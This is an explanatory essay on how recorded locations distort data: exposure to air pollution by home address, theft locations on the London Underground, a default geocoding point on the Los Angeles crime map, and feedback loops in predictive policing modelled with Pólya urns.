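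For nitrogen dioxide, the two measures agreed well in both countries, with an R² (the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for) of 0.78 to 0.79. For fine particles, R² was 0.76 in Switzerland and 0.56 in the Netherlands, where pollution levels varied very little. The averaging that Kwan describes also appeared in the Swiss data, where the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of nitrogen dioxide exposure was 13.9 micrograms per cubic metre at home and 10.6 along the tracked routes.

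Tracking hundreds of people for two weeks cannot show how pollution affects their death rate. *Associations between long-term air pollution exposure and mortality and cardiovascular morbidity* (Ndiaye, Vienneau and colleagues, 2025) used two large groups whose health had already been followed, about 3.5 million Swiss adults and about 33,000 people in the Netherlands. The researchers had no record of where these people went, so they used a computer model to give each person a plausible daily routine based on travel surveys, then calculated the pollution along the way.

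The results hardly changed whether the researchers estimated exposure from the home address or from simulated movement. In the Swiss group, the death rate from natural causes was 4% higher for people at the 75th percentile of nitrogen dioxide exposure than for those at the 25th when the researchers used the home address, and 3% higher when they used simulated movement. For fine particles, the difference was 1% with both methods. The two measures of exposure were closely correlated, with an R² above 0.97.

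That agreement is partly a product of the simulation, which starts from the home address and has no data on where each person works. De Hoogh and colleagues simulated 50 possible routines for each participant and took the average, which smooths out differences between neighbours. When they used a single random routine instead, agreement with the home address fell from 0.95 to 0.78 for nitrogen dioxide in the Netherlands, and from 0.99 to 0.93 in Switzerland. Real people follow one routine each, so the lower figures are more realistic.

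In *Personalised estimation of exposure to ambient air pollution*, Wood, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025) followed 768 Londoners aged 50 or over for up to 15 years and tested their memory and thinking. The researchers adjusted the pollution figure for each person's home to account for time spent in buildings, in vehicles and on the Underground, using travel diaries from 19,349 other Londoners matched by age group and area.

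With the home-based estimates, people at the 75th percentile of fine-particle exposure scored 0.14 points lower on a 20-point memory scale than those at the 25th. The adjusted exposures were much lower, largely because buildings keep out some outdoor pollution, but the differences in memory were similar. On a second test, naming as many animals as possible in a minute, the apparent harm was slightly greater with the adjusted exposures. As in the Swiss and Dutch simulation, nobody tracked the participants, and those of the same age group and area received the same adjustment.

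Wood and colleagues compare people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each measure, because the two measures have different ranges. This hides some of the averaging. If movement shrinks all the differences in exposure by a quarter, the gap between those percentiles also shrinks by a quarter, and the reported result stays the same. But the effect per microgram would be a third larger. That matters to a regulator deciding how many micrograms to allow, though not to someone asking whether pollution harms memory.

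The wider literature mostly supports using the home address to estimate exposure. Hoek, Vienneau and de Hoogh (2024), in *Does residential address-based exposure assessment for outdoor air pollution lead to bias*, found six studies comparing health effects under both kinds of measure, and five gave nearly identical results. Six other studies suggested that using the home address could lead to underestimates of 9% to 30%. The same three researchers also worked on both the Swiss and Dutch comparisons, so the three publications are not fully independent.

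Hoek and colleagues also found large differences between the two measures for individual people, which is compatible with nearly identical health effects. If one resident of a street works beside a motorway and another works in a park, estimates based on their home address are wrong for both, but in a large study such errors can cancel out. They then make the estimated health effect less precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The home address is therefore much safer for estimating an average effect across a population than for estimating one person's exposure. *Validity of mobility-based exposure assessment of air pollution* (Wei, Donaire Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared home-based and movement-based estimates with readings from pollution monitors carried by 41 Dutch adults. For fine particles, agreement with the monitors was 0.39 for home-based estimates and 0.64 for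 movement-based ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*Spatial Modeling in Environmental and Public Health Research* points out that the accuracy of the home address also differs between commuters and non-commuters, and between working and retired people. A comparison of pollution's effects on these groups would therefore have differential error, even if the estimate for the whole population was sound.

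### People who move house and people who choose their routes

People may also have lived elsewhere before their current address, which matters most for diseases that develop slowly, such as cancer. *Spatiotemporal air pollution exposure assessment* describes a Canadian study of lung cancer that collected 20 years of addresses. Only 40% of the participants had lived at their current address for the whole period. The researchers divided participants into five equal groups by exposure. About half fell into a different group when the researchers used only their current address instead of their full address history.

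Most of the error must have come from changes in the pollution itself, not from people moving house. When the researchers combined the full address histories with present-day pollution maps, so that only moves could cause errors, 14% to 17% of people were in the wrong group. Moves mattered more for exposure to major roads. Of the people who seemed unexposed at their current address, 30% had been exposed at an earlier one.

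The value of collecting address histories depends partly on how much the pollution varies over short distances. In a Canadian census study with 16 years of follow-up, *Ambient PM2.5, O3, and NO2 Exposures and Associations with Mortality*, ignoring house moves weakened the estimated link between nitrogen dioxide and death but made little difference to the link with ozone. The nitrogen dioxide estimates captured differences within a city, but the ozone estimates had a resolution of 21 km, so many people who moved would have had about the same estimated ozone level as before.

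More detailed records of movement can introduce a bias of their own, because people choose where they go. Suppose a study tracks people by GPS and finds that those who pass more shops selling soft drinks also drink more of them. Passing the shops may have led them to drink more, or they may have gone out of their way to visit the shops because they already liked soft drinks. Researchers call the second possibility *selective daily mobility bias*. The problem is milder with home addresses. People also choose where to live, but few would base that choice on where soft drinks are sold.

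The thesis *Beyond residence* tested for this bias by comparing people's diets with the snack and soft-drink outlets along their tracked commutes, and also along commutes generated by a model. Modelled routes leave out the detours that people choose, so if the bias were strong, diet should have been more closely linked to the outlets on the tracked routes, but there was no evidence of this. Commuters have to get to work and may have little freedom in how they get there, so the result may not apply to shopping or leisure trips.

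The objection is strongest for things that people seek out, such as food shops, gyms and parks. It is weaker for nitrogen dioxide, which few people consider when they plan a journey, but illness can still affect movement. Campbell and colleagues tracked three people in Christchurch, New Zealand, for a day, and a patient with chronic lung disease spent about five hours longer at home than an office worker. In a polluted neighbourhood, a sick person who stayed at home would have a higher measured exposure than a healthy neighbour who went out, and researchers could mistake this for evidence that the pollution had caused the illness. Simulated movement of the kind Ndiaye and colleagues used largely avoids this problem because the routes come from travel surveys rather than the person's own choices, but it therefore misses much of how exposure differs between people.

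## Crimes given a place by default: the London Underground and the Los Angeles crime map

Police have a similar difficulty recording where crimes against people on the move took place. A passenger pickpocketed on the London Underground may have no idea where it happened, but the police still have to record a location. In Los Angeles, the police had an address for each crime, but when a mapping program could not find the address, it assigned the crime a default point. In both cities, default locations moved enough crimes to change which places looked dangerous.

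### Thefts recorded where the journey ended

In the year to March 2012, police recorded 5,063 thefts on the Underground, about half of the crime they recorded there. *Above and below* (Newton, Partridge and Gill, 2014) reports that more than 75% of the thefts had no known time or place. More than a third of all recorded crime on the network therefore had no known location.

British Transport Police, the force responsible for the railways and the Underground, traditionally recorded such a theft at the station where the journey ended. Victims often discover the theft there, since people tend to notice a missing purse when they next reach for it. The rule is simple, and any two officers who apply it will record the same station. But it assigns thefts from a whole line to the stations where people get off. A commander who sent plain-clothes officers to those stations might be sending them where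 victims check their pockets rather than where thieves work.

British Transport Police's *About this website* warns that its crime map uses the station at the end of the journey when the exact location of a crime on a train is unknown, so stations at the ends of lines may show disproportionately high levels of on-train crime. The national crime map, police.uk, has a broader rule that assigns crimes on a moving train to the end destination of the journey. As worded, this rule would apply even if a passenger saw a thief take a phone and could name the two stations the train was between.

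Leaving out the thefts with no known location would not help much. The epidemiologists in Guangdong could exclude the few patients whose place of infection they could not determine, but doing the same on the Underground would remove three-quarters of the thefts. The remaining thefts would also be unusual, because victims who know where a theft happened probably noticed it at the time, and a skilled pickpocket's victims do not.

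### Splitting one theft among several places

Newton, a criminologist, and two analysts at London's transport authority describe an alternative called interstitial crime analysis, named after the interstices, or spaces in between, where many of these thefts happen. In their paper *Interstitial crime analysis* (Gill, Partridge and Newton, 2014), they trace the idea to research on burglary. If a family leaves home at nine and returns at five to find the house burgled, an analyst can assign an eighth of the burglary to each hour in between. Over many burglaries, the hours when a burglary could most often have happened get the highest totals.

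For thefts on a railway, the simplest version works like this:

1. Find out where the victim began the journey and where it ended, and list every station on the route.
2. Divide one theft equally among those stations, so that each of five stations gets a fifth.
3. If the victim knows where the theft happened, give that station the whole theft.
4. Add up each station's shares over all the victims.

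Suppose a line has five stations, A to E. Sixty victims travelled from A to E and 40 from B to E, and none of them knows where the theft happened. The end-of-journey rule puts all 100 thefts at E. With equal splitting, the first group adds 60/5 = 12 thefts to every station, and the second adds 40/4 = 10 to every station except A.

| Station | End-of-journey rule | Equal split among stations | Score by London's method |
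|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 22 | 36 |
| C | 0 | 22 | 36 |
| D | 0 | 22 | 36 |
| E | 100 | 22 | 36 |

The last column follows the more detailed version that Newton and colleagues used in London, which also allows for thefts on trains. They divided each theft among the stations where the passenger started, changed trains and finished, and the stretches of track in between. In one of their examples, a woman travels from King's Cross to Oxford Circus on a single line and then finds her purse missing. The two stations and the three stretches of track between them each get a fifth of the theft. The stations where the train stopped along the way get no share of their own.

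On the line from A to E, the 60 longer journeys each have two stations and four stretches of track, so each of these six places gets 10 thefts. The 40 shorter journeys each have two stations and three stretches, so each of these five places gets 8. A station's score is its own thefts plus those on the stretches next to it. Nobody started, changed or finished at C, but the stretches on either side have 18 thefts each, so its score is 36. The scores add up to more than 100 because most stretches count towards two stations.

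Both versions give the same ranking. Neither can single out a dangerous station from these journeys, because every victim passed through B, C, D and E. The only real evidence in the data is that 40 of the victims had never been at A.

From early 2013, police could use an automated version for thefts on the Underground. According to Gill and colleagues, officers could choose the hours, line and direction of travel, then look up the individual thefts behind a high-risk stretch.

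### When equal shares are wrong

The method assumes that a theft was equally likely at every place on the victim's journey. If the pickpockets worked only at C, the true count there would be 100, but equal splitting would give C only 22, the same as each of three stations where nothing happened. This is still better than the old rule, which would have given C none, but an officer using the results would have no reason to choose C over its neighbours.

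Victims from other routes can help show where the thefts happen. Suppose C is also on a second line with stations V, W, X and Y, and pickpockets at C rob another 50 people who are travelling the whole length of that line. Each of the line's five stations gets 10 more thefts, so C now stands out with 32, compared with 22 each at B, D and E. But 150 thefts actually happened at C. Newton and colleagues acknowledge that their measure probably underestimates the risk at the worst stations and overestimates it at the safest. They also divided each interchange's score by the number of lines it serves, which in this example would lower C's score to 16, below B, D and E.

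The method also gives a ten-minute ride between two suburban stations the same share as a ninety-second ride in the centre, though a thief has much longer to pick a victim on the first. Gill and colleagues suggest using travel times to refine the model. Newton and colleagues add that the risk could depend on the wait at each platform, the number of carriages and where passengers tend to stand. An analyst could weight each place differently, but choosing good weights requires some knowledge of where thefts happen, which is what the analyst is using the method to find out.

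To compare busy and quiet stations, Newton and colleagues divided each station's score by its number of passenger journeys, which they based on people entering and leaving. But the score also includes shares of thefts from passengers who only rode through the station. A quiet station between two busy ones can therefore have a high theft rate even if no thefts happened there.

### Comparing thefts inside and outside the ticket barriers

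Newton and colleagues used both recording methods to ask whether thefts inside the Underground were related to thefts above it. They took 4,237 thefts from the year to March 2012 that happened "below ground", meaning beyond the ticket barriers, on a platform or a train. They estimated the theft rate per million passenger journeys at each of 249 stations, under the old rule and under the new method.

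They compared these rates with the rate of thefts from the person in the public part of each station, outside the barriers, where the location was known. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the stations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Under the end-of-journey rule, the correlation was .045, which is indistinguishable from zero. With interstitial crime analysis, it was .280, which chance would rarely produce with 249 stations. For thefts from the person in the streets within 250 metres of each station, the correlation rose from .108 to .228.

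The choice of rule affected the advice to the police. British Transport Police cover the stations and trains, while the Metropolitan Police or the City of London Police cover the streets outside. Newton and colleagues concluded that the same offenders probably work on both sides of the barriers and that the forces should plan more joint operations. An analyst using the old rule would have found little evidence of a connection and might have advised the forces to keep working separately.

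But a higher correlation doesn't prove that the new locations are more accurate. If thefts on trains were unrelated to thefts in ticket halls, the more accurate method would produce a correlation near zero. Newton and colleagues were using the correlation to investigate whether the two are related, so it can't also show which method is better. Both rates are also divided by the same passenger numbers, which could make quiet stations look dangerous on both lists. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate of shoplifting at stations is divided by those numbers too, and its correlation with the new estimates was negative (−.277). But many quiet stations may have no shops to steal from, so shoplifting is an imperfect comparison.

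The best case for interstitial crime analysis is that the old rule picks one place on each route for reasons that have little to do with thieves, while the new method at least keeps the other places in consideration. A direct test would take thefts whose location is known, perhaps from camera footage, hide the location and see which method came closer to it. Newton and colleagues cite a comparison of this family of methods for estimating the *time* of a crime, in which splitting was the most accurate, but they report no such test for places on the Underground. Such a test would have few confirmed cases to use, since police solved only about 4% of thefts there.

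### The most dangerous corner in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, software set the default location. The city's police department launched a public online crime map in March 2006, and for three years it consistently showed the 200 block of West 1st Street as the most likely place in the city to become a victim of crime. The block was in front of the offices of the *Los Angeles Times* and a short walk from the new police headquarters. The newspaper reported in *Highest crime rate in L.A.?* (2009) that the spot was actually quiet. It counted 1,380 crimes mapped to this point in the six months to March 2009, or 4% of all the crimes on the map. These were real crimes that had happened elsewhere, many of them in the San Fernando Valley, on the Westside or in South Los Angeles.

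The error arose in *geocoding*, the process of turning a written address into coordinates. A geocoding program typically breaks the address into parts, such as the house number, street name and city, and looks for a matching street in its database. If it finds none, it may use a less exact location. For example, the program behind the police map could not interpret the intersection of Paloma Street and Adams Boulevard, so it used a single point representing all of Los Angeles, near 1st and Spring streets.

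A program can also match an address to the wrong place. Typing "68th St." instead of "W. 68th St." can move a crime to another neighbourhood or another city. Some addresses exist both downtown and in San Pedro, about twenty miles to the south. On the police map, hundreds of crimes from South Los Angeles appeared dozens of blocks too far north, and a few crimes appeared as far away as Catalina Island. These crimes were not placed at the default point, so 4% is a minimum for the share of crimes in the wrong place.

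The program put all of the misplaced crimes, 4% of the total, on one corner, while the other 33,000 or so were spread over a huge area. If it had scattered the misplaced crimes at random over the city, few people would have been misled. *Inaccuracy, Uncertainty and the Space-Time Permutation Scan Statistic*, a study of methods for finding clusters, cites research in which geocoding errors in only 1% of the observations affected measures of local clustering.

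The places that lost crimes are harder to spot on a map than the false cluster where those crimes were put. If a program can't interpret the name of an intersection, it will presumably fail every time a crime happens there, and the intersection will look safe even if many people are robbed. The police had a hint of this when a resident of Studio City complained that a crime against him was missing from the map, but the sergeant in charge of the website assumed that the entry had expired. The false cluster was also easy to overlook, because the site showed only seven days of crimes at a time and deleted them after six months.

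Meanwhile the error spread to other websites. EveryBlock, which collected local data from many sources, used the police department's coordinates and consistently ranked one downtown postal code as the most dangerous in the city. Its founder said someone had given the data a "human sniff test" before publication, but this did not expose the problem. A reader who compared the two sites might have taken their agreement as confirmation, although both used coordinates from the same program.

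After the newspaper raised the problem, the company responsible for the geocoding stopped using the downtown point. As a first step, it gave the unmatched crimes, old and new, a latitude and longitude of zero, a point in the Atlantic off West Africa. This removed the false cluster and made the failures easy to count, because no crime in Los Angeles could have those coordinates. But it did not return any crimes to the neighbourhoods where they happened, which would have required correcting the addresses or improving the matching. The contractor that designed the site promised to fix the problems.

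The police did not use this map to decide where to send officers. Their internal crime-tracking system, CompStat, mapped crimes by a different procedure, so there is no reason to think the false cluster brought extra patrols to 1st Street. The map could instead have misled residents, whom officers encouraged to search it for patterns. A model that assigned patrols by recorded crime, however, could have sent officers to a quiet corner day after day because of the same 4%.

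### Locations changed on purpose

The police.uk map deliberately moves crimes to protect victims' privacy. The website has a fixed list of points, such as the middle of a street, a park or a shopping centre, and shows each crime at the nearest one. According to *About data.police.uk*, the area around each point contains either at least eight postal addresses or none, so a reader can't easily link a burglary to one house. If the nearest point is more than 20 km away, the site sets the coordinates to zero, as the Los Angeles contractor did. These shifts add to any errors in the police forces' own geocoding, which the same page estimates is 60% to 97% accurate, depending on the force.

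Tompson, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *UK open source crime data*, measured the effect by comparing the public data with the original records of one large metropolitan force, for five types of crime and at four geographical scales. The public count differed substantially from the police count in 80% of postcodes, which in Britain often cover only part of a street. The error was smaller in larger areas, as one would expect when crimes are moved only a short distance. A postcode with no map point of its own loses all its crimes to a neighbour, but both are usually in the same district, so the district's total hardly changes.

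So although the website shifts nearly every crime, it distorts a comparison of large districts less than the Los Angeles program could by moving 4% of crimes across the city. Researchers can reduce the distortion further by choosing a suitable scale. In *Describing the geographical linkage between the UK Millennium Cohort Study and crime*, Libuy, Fitzsimons and Church counted the crimes within 500 or 1,600 metres of the homes of 11,365 young people. They point out that the larger radius reduces the error from shifted crimes but describes the area around each home less precisely.

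The shifts have also made it possible to test whether people respond to the recorded location of a crime rather than to the crime itself. In *Estimating the effects of crime maps on house prices*, Zhang, Adepeju and Thomas (2022) proposed comparing homes with the same amount of real crime nearby but different amounts on the public map. Because the map opened in 2011, they could also check whether any difference in prices existed before buyers could see the map. PERU's *estimating the effect of crime maps on house prices* summarises the initial findings, in which each additional crime on the map, which may have happened on another street, lowered prices by 0.04% to 0.1%, depending on the method of analysis. That is £60 to £150 on a house worth £150,000.

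## Drug crime in Oakland: how patrol records steer the next patrol

A police patrol can add crimes to a crime map, because officers record offences they come across. If the police also use their records to decide where to patrol, the result is a feedback loop. A house buyer who avoids a street because of the crimes shown there creates no such loop, because that decision adds no crimes to the map.

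The strength of the loop depends on how crimes get into the data. A *reported incident* is a crime that enters the data because a victim or witness told the police. A *discovered incident* enters the data because an officer was there to see it. Most burglaries are reported incidents, because the owner comes home, finds a broken window and calls the police, wherever the patrols are. People who buy or carry drugs rarely report it, so a map of possession offences mostly shows where drugs and officers were in the same place. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a comparison with earthquakes, which scientists can count wherever they happen because seismographs, unlike police officers, are everywhere.

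### How PredPol chose where to send officers

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to pick small areas for extra patrols. The American company PredPol was one of the largest vendors of such systems, and one of the few to publish its method. (It later changed its name to Geolitica, and according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) it was due to close at the end of 2023.)

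The method comes from the study of earthquakes, where each shock makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while. Crimes such as burglary show a similar pattern, with a higher risk close to a recent one. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided police districts into boxes 150 metres on each side. For each box, they estimated the rate of crime as

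rate = *μ* + the sum of *θω* exp(−*ωs*) over all past crimes in the box,

where *s* is the number of days since each crime. The background rate *μ* is constant, and is high in boxes where the police recorded many crimes over the past year. Each crime then adds a temporary increase. *θ* is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and *ω* determines how fast the effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, with *θ* = 0.3 and *ω* = 0.1. Straight after a burglary, the rate rises by 0.03, to 0.05. A week later it is about 0.035, and after a month it is nearly back to 0.02. Two burglaries in the same week would move the box well up the list.

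Every day at 4 a.m., the software recalculated the rates from the previous 365 days of records and ranked the boxes. The police received a map of the top 20 in each division, and officers went there when they had time. The model used only the type, time and place of past crimes, and no information about residents. The software converted addresses to coordinates automatically, so a geocoding error like the one on the Los Angeles crime map would have carried over into the forecast.

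PredPol was good at predicting recorded crime. In Maidstone, in the English county of Kent, Mohler and colleagues compared the boxes where PredPol predicted crime with those chosen by a police analyst, on days when officers saw neither set. PredPol's boxes covered about 0.1% of the land and contained 9.8% of the recorded crimes, while the analyst's contained 6.8%. But the test counted only recorded crimes, and a model trained on police records will have the same gaps as those records.

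### The Oakland simulation

To find out what police records miss, researchers need a measure of crime that does not come from the police. For illegal drugs, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a large national health survey that asks people about their drug use. They combined it with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, which is a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographics. From this they estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

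They estimated that drug use was spread across Oakland, roughly in line with population density. In the 2010 police records, however, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran the PredPol algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011. The squares of the city it would have marked for extra patrols were mostly those already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups.

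This result involves no feedback loop, because the records stayed the same whichever squares the algorithm marked for patrol. To create one, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more drug crime in any marked square, and they added these extra crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted crime rate in the marked squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, compared with a run without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries but doesn't estimate how many officers would make. The assumption also limits the loop, since a square can never gain more than 20% on top of its historical crimes.

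All of this happened on a computer. According to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, the Oakland police turned down predictive policing.

Lum replied to critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). Some had pointed out that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. The article had simplified its description of the Oakland data, which also included drug incidents that led to no arrest. Lum considers these data very similar to the data PredPol used. Others objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime at all. Lum answered that drug crime was chosen because the health survey made a comparison possible, and that any reasonable model trained on the same records would have made similar predictions.

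PredPol's developers have a better version of this objection. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) argue that most place-based systems use crimes that victims report, such as robbery and burglary, so any loop would direct patrols towards places where people call the police. Lum replies that people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call, so reported crime is also a biased sample. Both points can be true, because uneven reporting makes the records misleading but does not make them more misleading every month unless patrols change how often people report crimes. Drug possession is close to the worst case for a feedback loop, so the size of the effect in Oakland is a poor guide to its size for burglary.

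The estimate of true drug use also has a weakness, because it places all drug use at the user's home. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) states this assumption. Lum defends it by citing research that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and by noting that about 65% of the Oakland incidents were for possession rather than dealing. But police record possession where they find someone carrying drugs, and a person who smokes at home may have bought the drugs across town. If people from all over Oakland went to West Oakland to buy, fair policing would still produce more arrests there than the number of users living there would predict. These trips are unlikely to explain all of a 200-fold difference, but they could explain some of it. The simulated loop does not depend on this estimate, because it used only the police records and the 20%.

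### A city reduced to an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how far such a loop can go. They reduced the city to two districts, A and B, and the police to one officer. The district's records become balls in an urn:

1. Put in one red ball for each past crime recorded in A and one black ball for each in B.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random and put it back. Send the officer to A if it is red and to B if it is black.
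3. If the officer finds a crime, add a ball of the same colour.

Eggenberger and Pólya introduced this kind of urn in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease (Renlund, 2010, *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*). In the model, the more infected patients a doctor has seen, the more likely the next patient is to be infected.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district. The patrols should then be split equally, but the urn doesn't tend toward an equal split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols sent to A is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. With ten of each, the share will probably end up between 29% and 71%. With 300 red balls and 100 black ones, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more, it will stay close to 75%. On average the loop doesn't worsen this imbalance, but collecting more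 data won't correct it.

If the rates differ at all, the outcome is more extreme. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get 52.4% of the patrols (11/21), but in the long run it gets all of them. Each of B's black balls brings in new balls slightly faster than each of A's red ones, so the ratio of black to red keeps growing.

This can take a very long time, because each new record changes the proportions less as old records pile up. By a rough calculation from the same model, if the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and there is one patrol a day, the share of patrols sent to B takes about 37 years to reach 60% and roughly nine billion years to reach 90%. A hundred patrols a day would cut these times to a few months and 90 million years.

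Dropping old records makes the loop much faster. If 1% of the balls disappear every day, and there are enough patrols for luck to average out, B's share rises from 50% to 90% in six to seven years. In Los Angeles, PredPol used only the past 365 days of records, which kept its forecasts up to date but also removed the evidence from earlier patrols elsewhere.

### The Oakland districts in the urn

Ensign and colleagues next used Lum and Isaac's data to model real districts with the urn. They chose the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime and a third at random.

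| District | Recorded incidents at the start | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Random | 7 | 2.36 |

The top district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but only 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

If patrols were split between the top two districts in proportion to estimated drug use, the top district would get 56.7% of them. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model 1,000 times for 1,000 days each, with 1% of the balls disappearing each day, and it converged to sending 100% of the patrols to the top district. They report similar results when no balls disappear. The gap between these districts is much wider than the gap between 10% and 11%, so the feedback loop has a larger difference to amplify.

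So far every record has been a discovered incident. Reported incidents help because they arrive from both districts every day, including the one without a patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that they reduce the error but don't remove it, and derived a formula for the result. With the Oakland rates, the formula gives these long-run shares:

| Weight of reported incidents in the data | Patrols sent to the top district |
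|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Even a small proportion of reported incidents stops the urn from sending every patrol to one district, and at equal weights the error is only about three percentage points. That supports Brantingham and colleagues' argument about systems based on reported crime. But the formula assumes that people in both districts report crimes at the true rate, whatever the police do. Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes their result look better than it should. When they repeated the test with the PredPol algorithm instead of the urn, PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many reported incidents.

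### Dropping records to stop the loop

The loop arises because a district's incident count depends on how often police visit as well as how much crime occurs there. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police patrol the district. If A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, the program discards 90% of the incidents officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B.

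For example, suppose 900 patrols go to district A and 100 to district B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. The patrols find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, so A appears to have nine times as much crime. The correction keeps 9 of A's 90 records and 9 of B's 10, so the two districts look the same, as they should.

Survey statisticians have used the same idea since 1952, when Horvitz and Thompson published a way to handle samples in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others. *Horvitz–Thompson weighting* multiplies each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection. Dividing A's 90 crimes by 0.9 and B's 10 crimes by 0.1 gives 100 for each. Weighting keeps all 100 records, including the 82 that dropping would discard. But the estimate for B still rests on ten crimes, each counted ten times, so one unusual week in B can change it a lot.

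With the correction, the urn appeared to converge to the right shares for both pairs of Oakland districts. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol, filtering the incoming data without changing the algorithm. They ran 300 one-year simulations, training on the previous 180 days of records. Without the filter, the share of patrols sent to each district varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct value. With it, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around that value.

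When the data include reported incidents, only those that officers discovered themselves should go through the filter, because a call from a resident doesn't depend on where the officer was. A police force would therefore need to know how it learned of each crime. Mohler and colleagues list the date, time, crime type and address as the details that went from the police database to PredPol, and none of these would show whether a crime was reported or discovered.

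SoundThinking, the company that hired PredPol's engineers, sells a patrol system called ResourceRouter. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024), Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, several of whom worked at the company, doubt that Ensign and colleagues' correction suits this system. They consider the correction tailored to systems trained on arrests, whereas ResourceRouter mostly uses crimes that residents report, along with information such as the weather and the location of bars and shops that sell alcohol. ResourceRouter also limits repeat visits by showing officers a 15-minute timer for each area and blocking the area for a set time after a visit. That should weaken a feedback loop by spreading patrols out, although the researchers did not test this.

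### When the officer's record goes to the wrong district

Ensign and colleagues assume that every discovered crime is recorded in the district where the officer found it. The following calculation extends their model by dropping that assumption. It is not one of their published results.

Suppose that only discovered incidents count, and that a share *m* of the crimes found in B is recorded under A, while none of those found in A is recorded under B. An officer usually knows where a crime happened, but a computer program may still put it in the wrong place, as happened to at least 4% of the crimes on the Los Angeles map.

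Let *a* and *b* be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A and to B, and let *x* be the share of patrols sent to A. An average patrol then adds *xa* + (1 − *x*)*mb* records to A, and *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b* records to the two districts together. The patrols stop shifting when A's share of the new records equals its share of the patrols:

*x* = [*xa* + (1 − *x*)*mb*] / [*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*].

One solution is *x* = 1, with every patrol in A. The other is

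*x* = *mb* / (*b* − *a*).

Renlund proved which of these solutions the urn approaches. If B has more crime and the second solution is below 1, the share of patrols sent to A settles at that solution. Otherwise, all patrols end up in A.

| Chance of finding a crime in A and B | Share of B's crimes recorded under A | Patrols to A without the correction | With the correction | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
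| 10% and 11% | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 10% and 11% | 4% | 44% | 49.7% | 47.6% |
| 10% and 11% | 10% | 100% | 52.9% | 47.6% |
| 10% and 10% | 0 | Depends on the starting records | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 10% | 4% | 100% | 52% | 50% |

When the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, recording 4% of B's crimes under A sends 44% of patrols to A. This is close to the correct 47.6%, and much better than the 0% that A gets when every record is right, because the misrecorded crimes keep A in the data. The close match is luck, since each additional percentage point of misrecorded crimes moves 11% of patrols to A. A gets 22% of patrols if 2% of B's crimes are misrecorded, and 88% if 8% are. Above 9.1%, every patrol goes to A, even though B has more crime.

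When the two districts have equal crime, any misallocation eventually sends every patrol to A. In the one-off comparison of two districts at the start, a small one-way error caused a small distortion. Here the distortion grows because B loses a few records to A in every round and none move from A to B.

These are also long-run results. If 1% of records disappear each day, a 4% error moves A's average share from 50% to 75% in just under five years. If the system keeps every record, the change is far slower. A police force would probably redraw its districts or change its software before the patrols reached their final state, but until then the patrols would keep drifting in the wrong direction.

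The published correction stops the runaway feedback but doesn't fix the recording error. It drops incidents according to where the officer was patrolling, to offset how often each district is visited, but it doesn't move a crime back to the district where it happened. If the two districts have equal crime and A's records include all of its own crimes plus 4% of B's, A's share settles at 52% instead of 50%.

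The location of a discovered incident is easier to check than that of a theft on the London Underground, because an officer was there. If the police keep a log of where each patrol went, they can compare it with the district in the crime record. If an officer spent the whole shift in district B but recorded a crime in district A, the recorded district is probably wrong. Reported incidents can't be checked this way, because the officer who takes the report may never have been near the crime.

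### What the two-district model leaves out

Real cities have many more than two districts, and a default location can collect crimes from all of them. Suppose there are 100 districts with equal crime, and software records 4% of the crimes from each of the other 99 under district A. Even with Horvitz–Thompson weighting, A would get 4.96% of the patrols, about five times its fair share. This error is proportionally much larger than in the two-district example, where A got 52%, because it grows with the number of districts whose crimes are recorded under the default location. Ensign and colleagues expect their correction to work for more than two regions, but warn that the much smaller patrol probabilities could cause technical difficulties.

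The urn also sends patrols in proportion to the records, so a district with a tenth of the records still gets about a tenth of the visits. PredPol instead ranked the boxes and listed the top 20. If the lone officer always went to the district with more records, the one that started with 379 records would never catch up with the one that started with 609, even if it had more crime, because no officer would go there to discover it. The correction would not help, because it can't give extra weight to undiscovered crimes. To use the correction, a police force would have to send some patrols to places the model ranked low.

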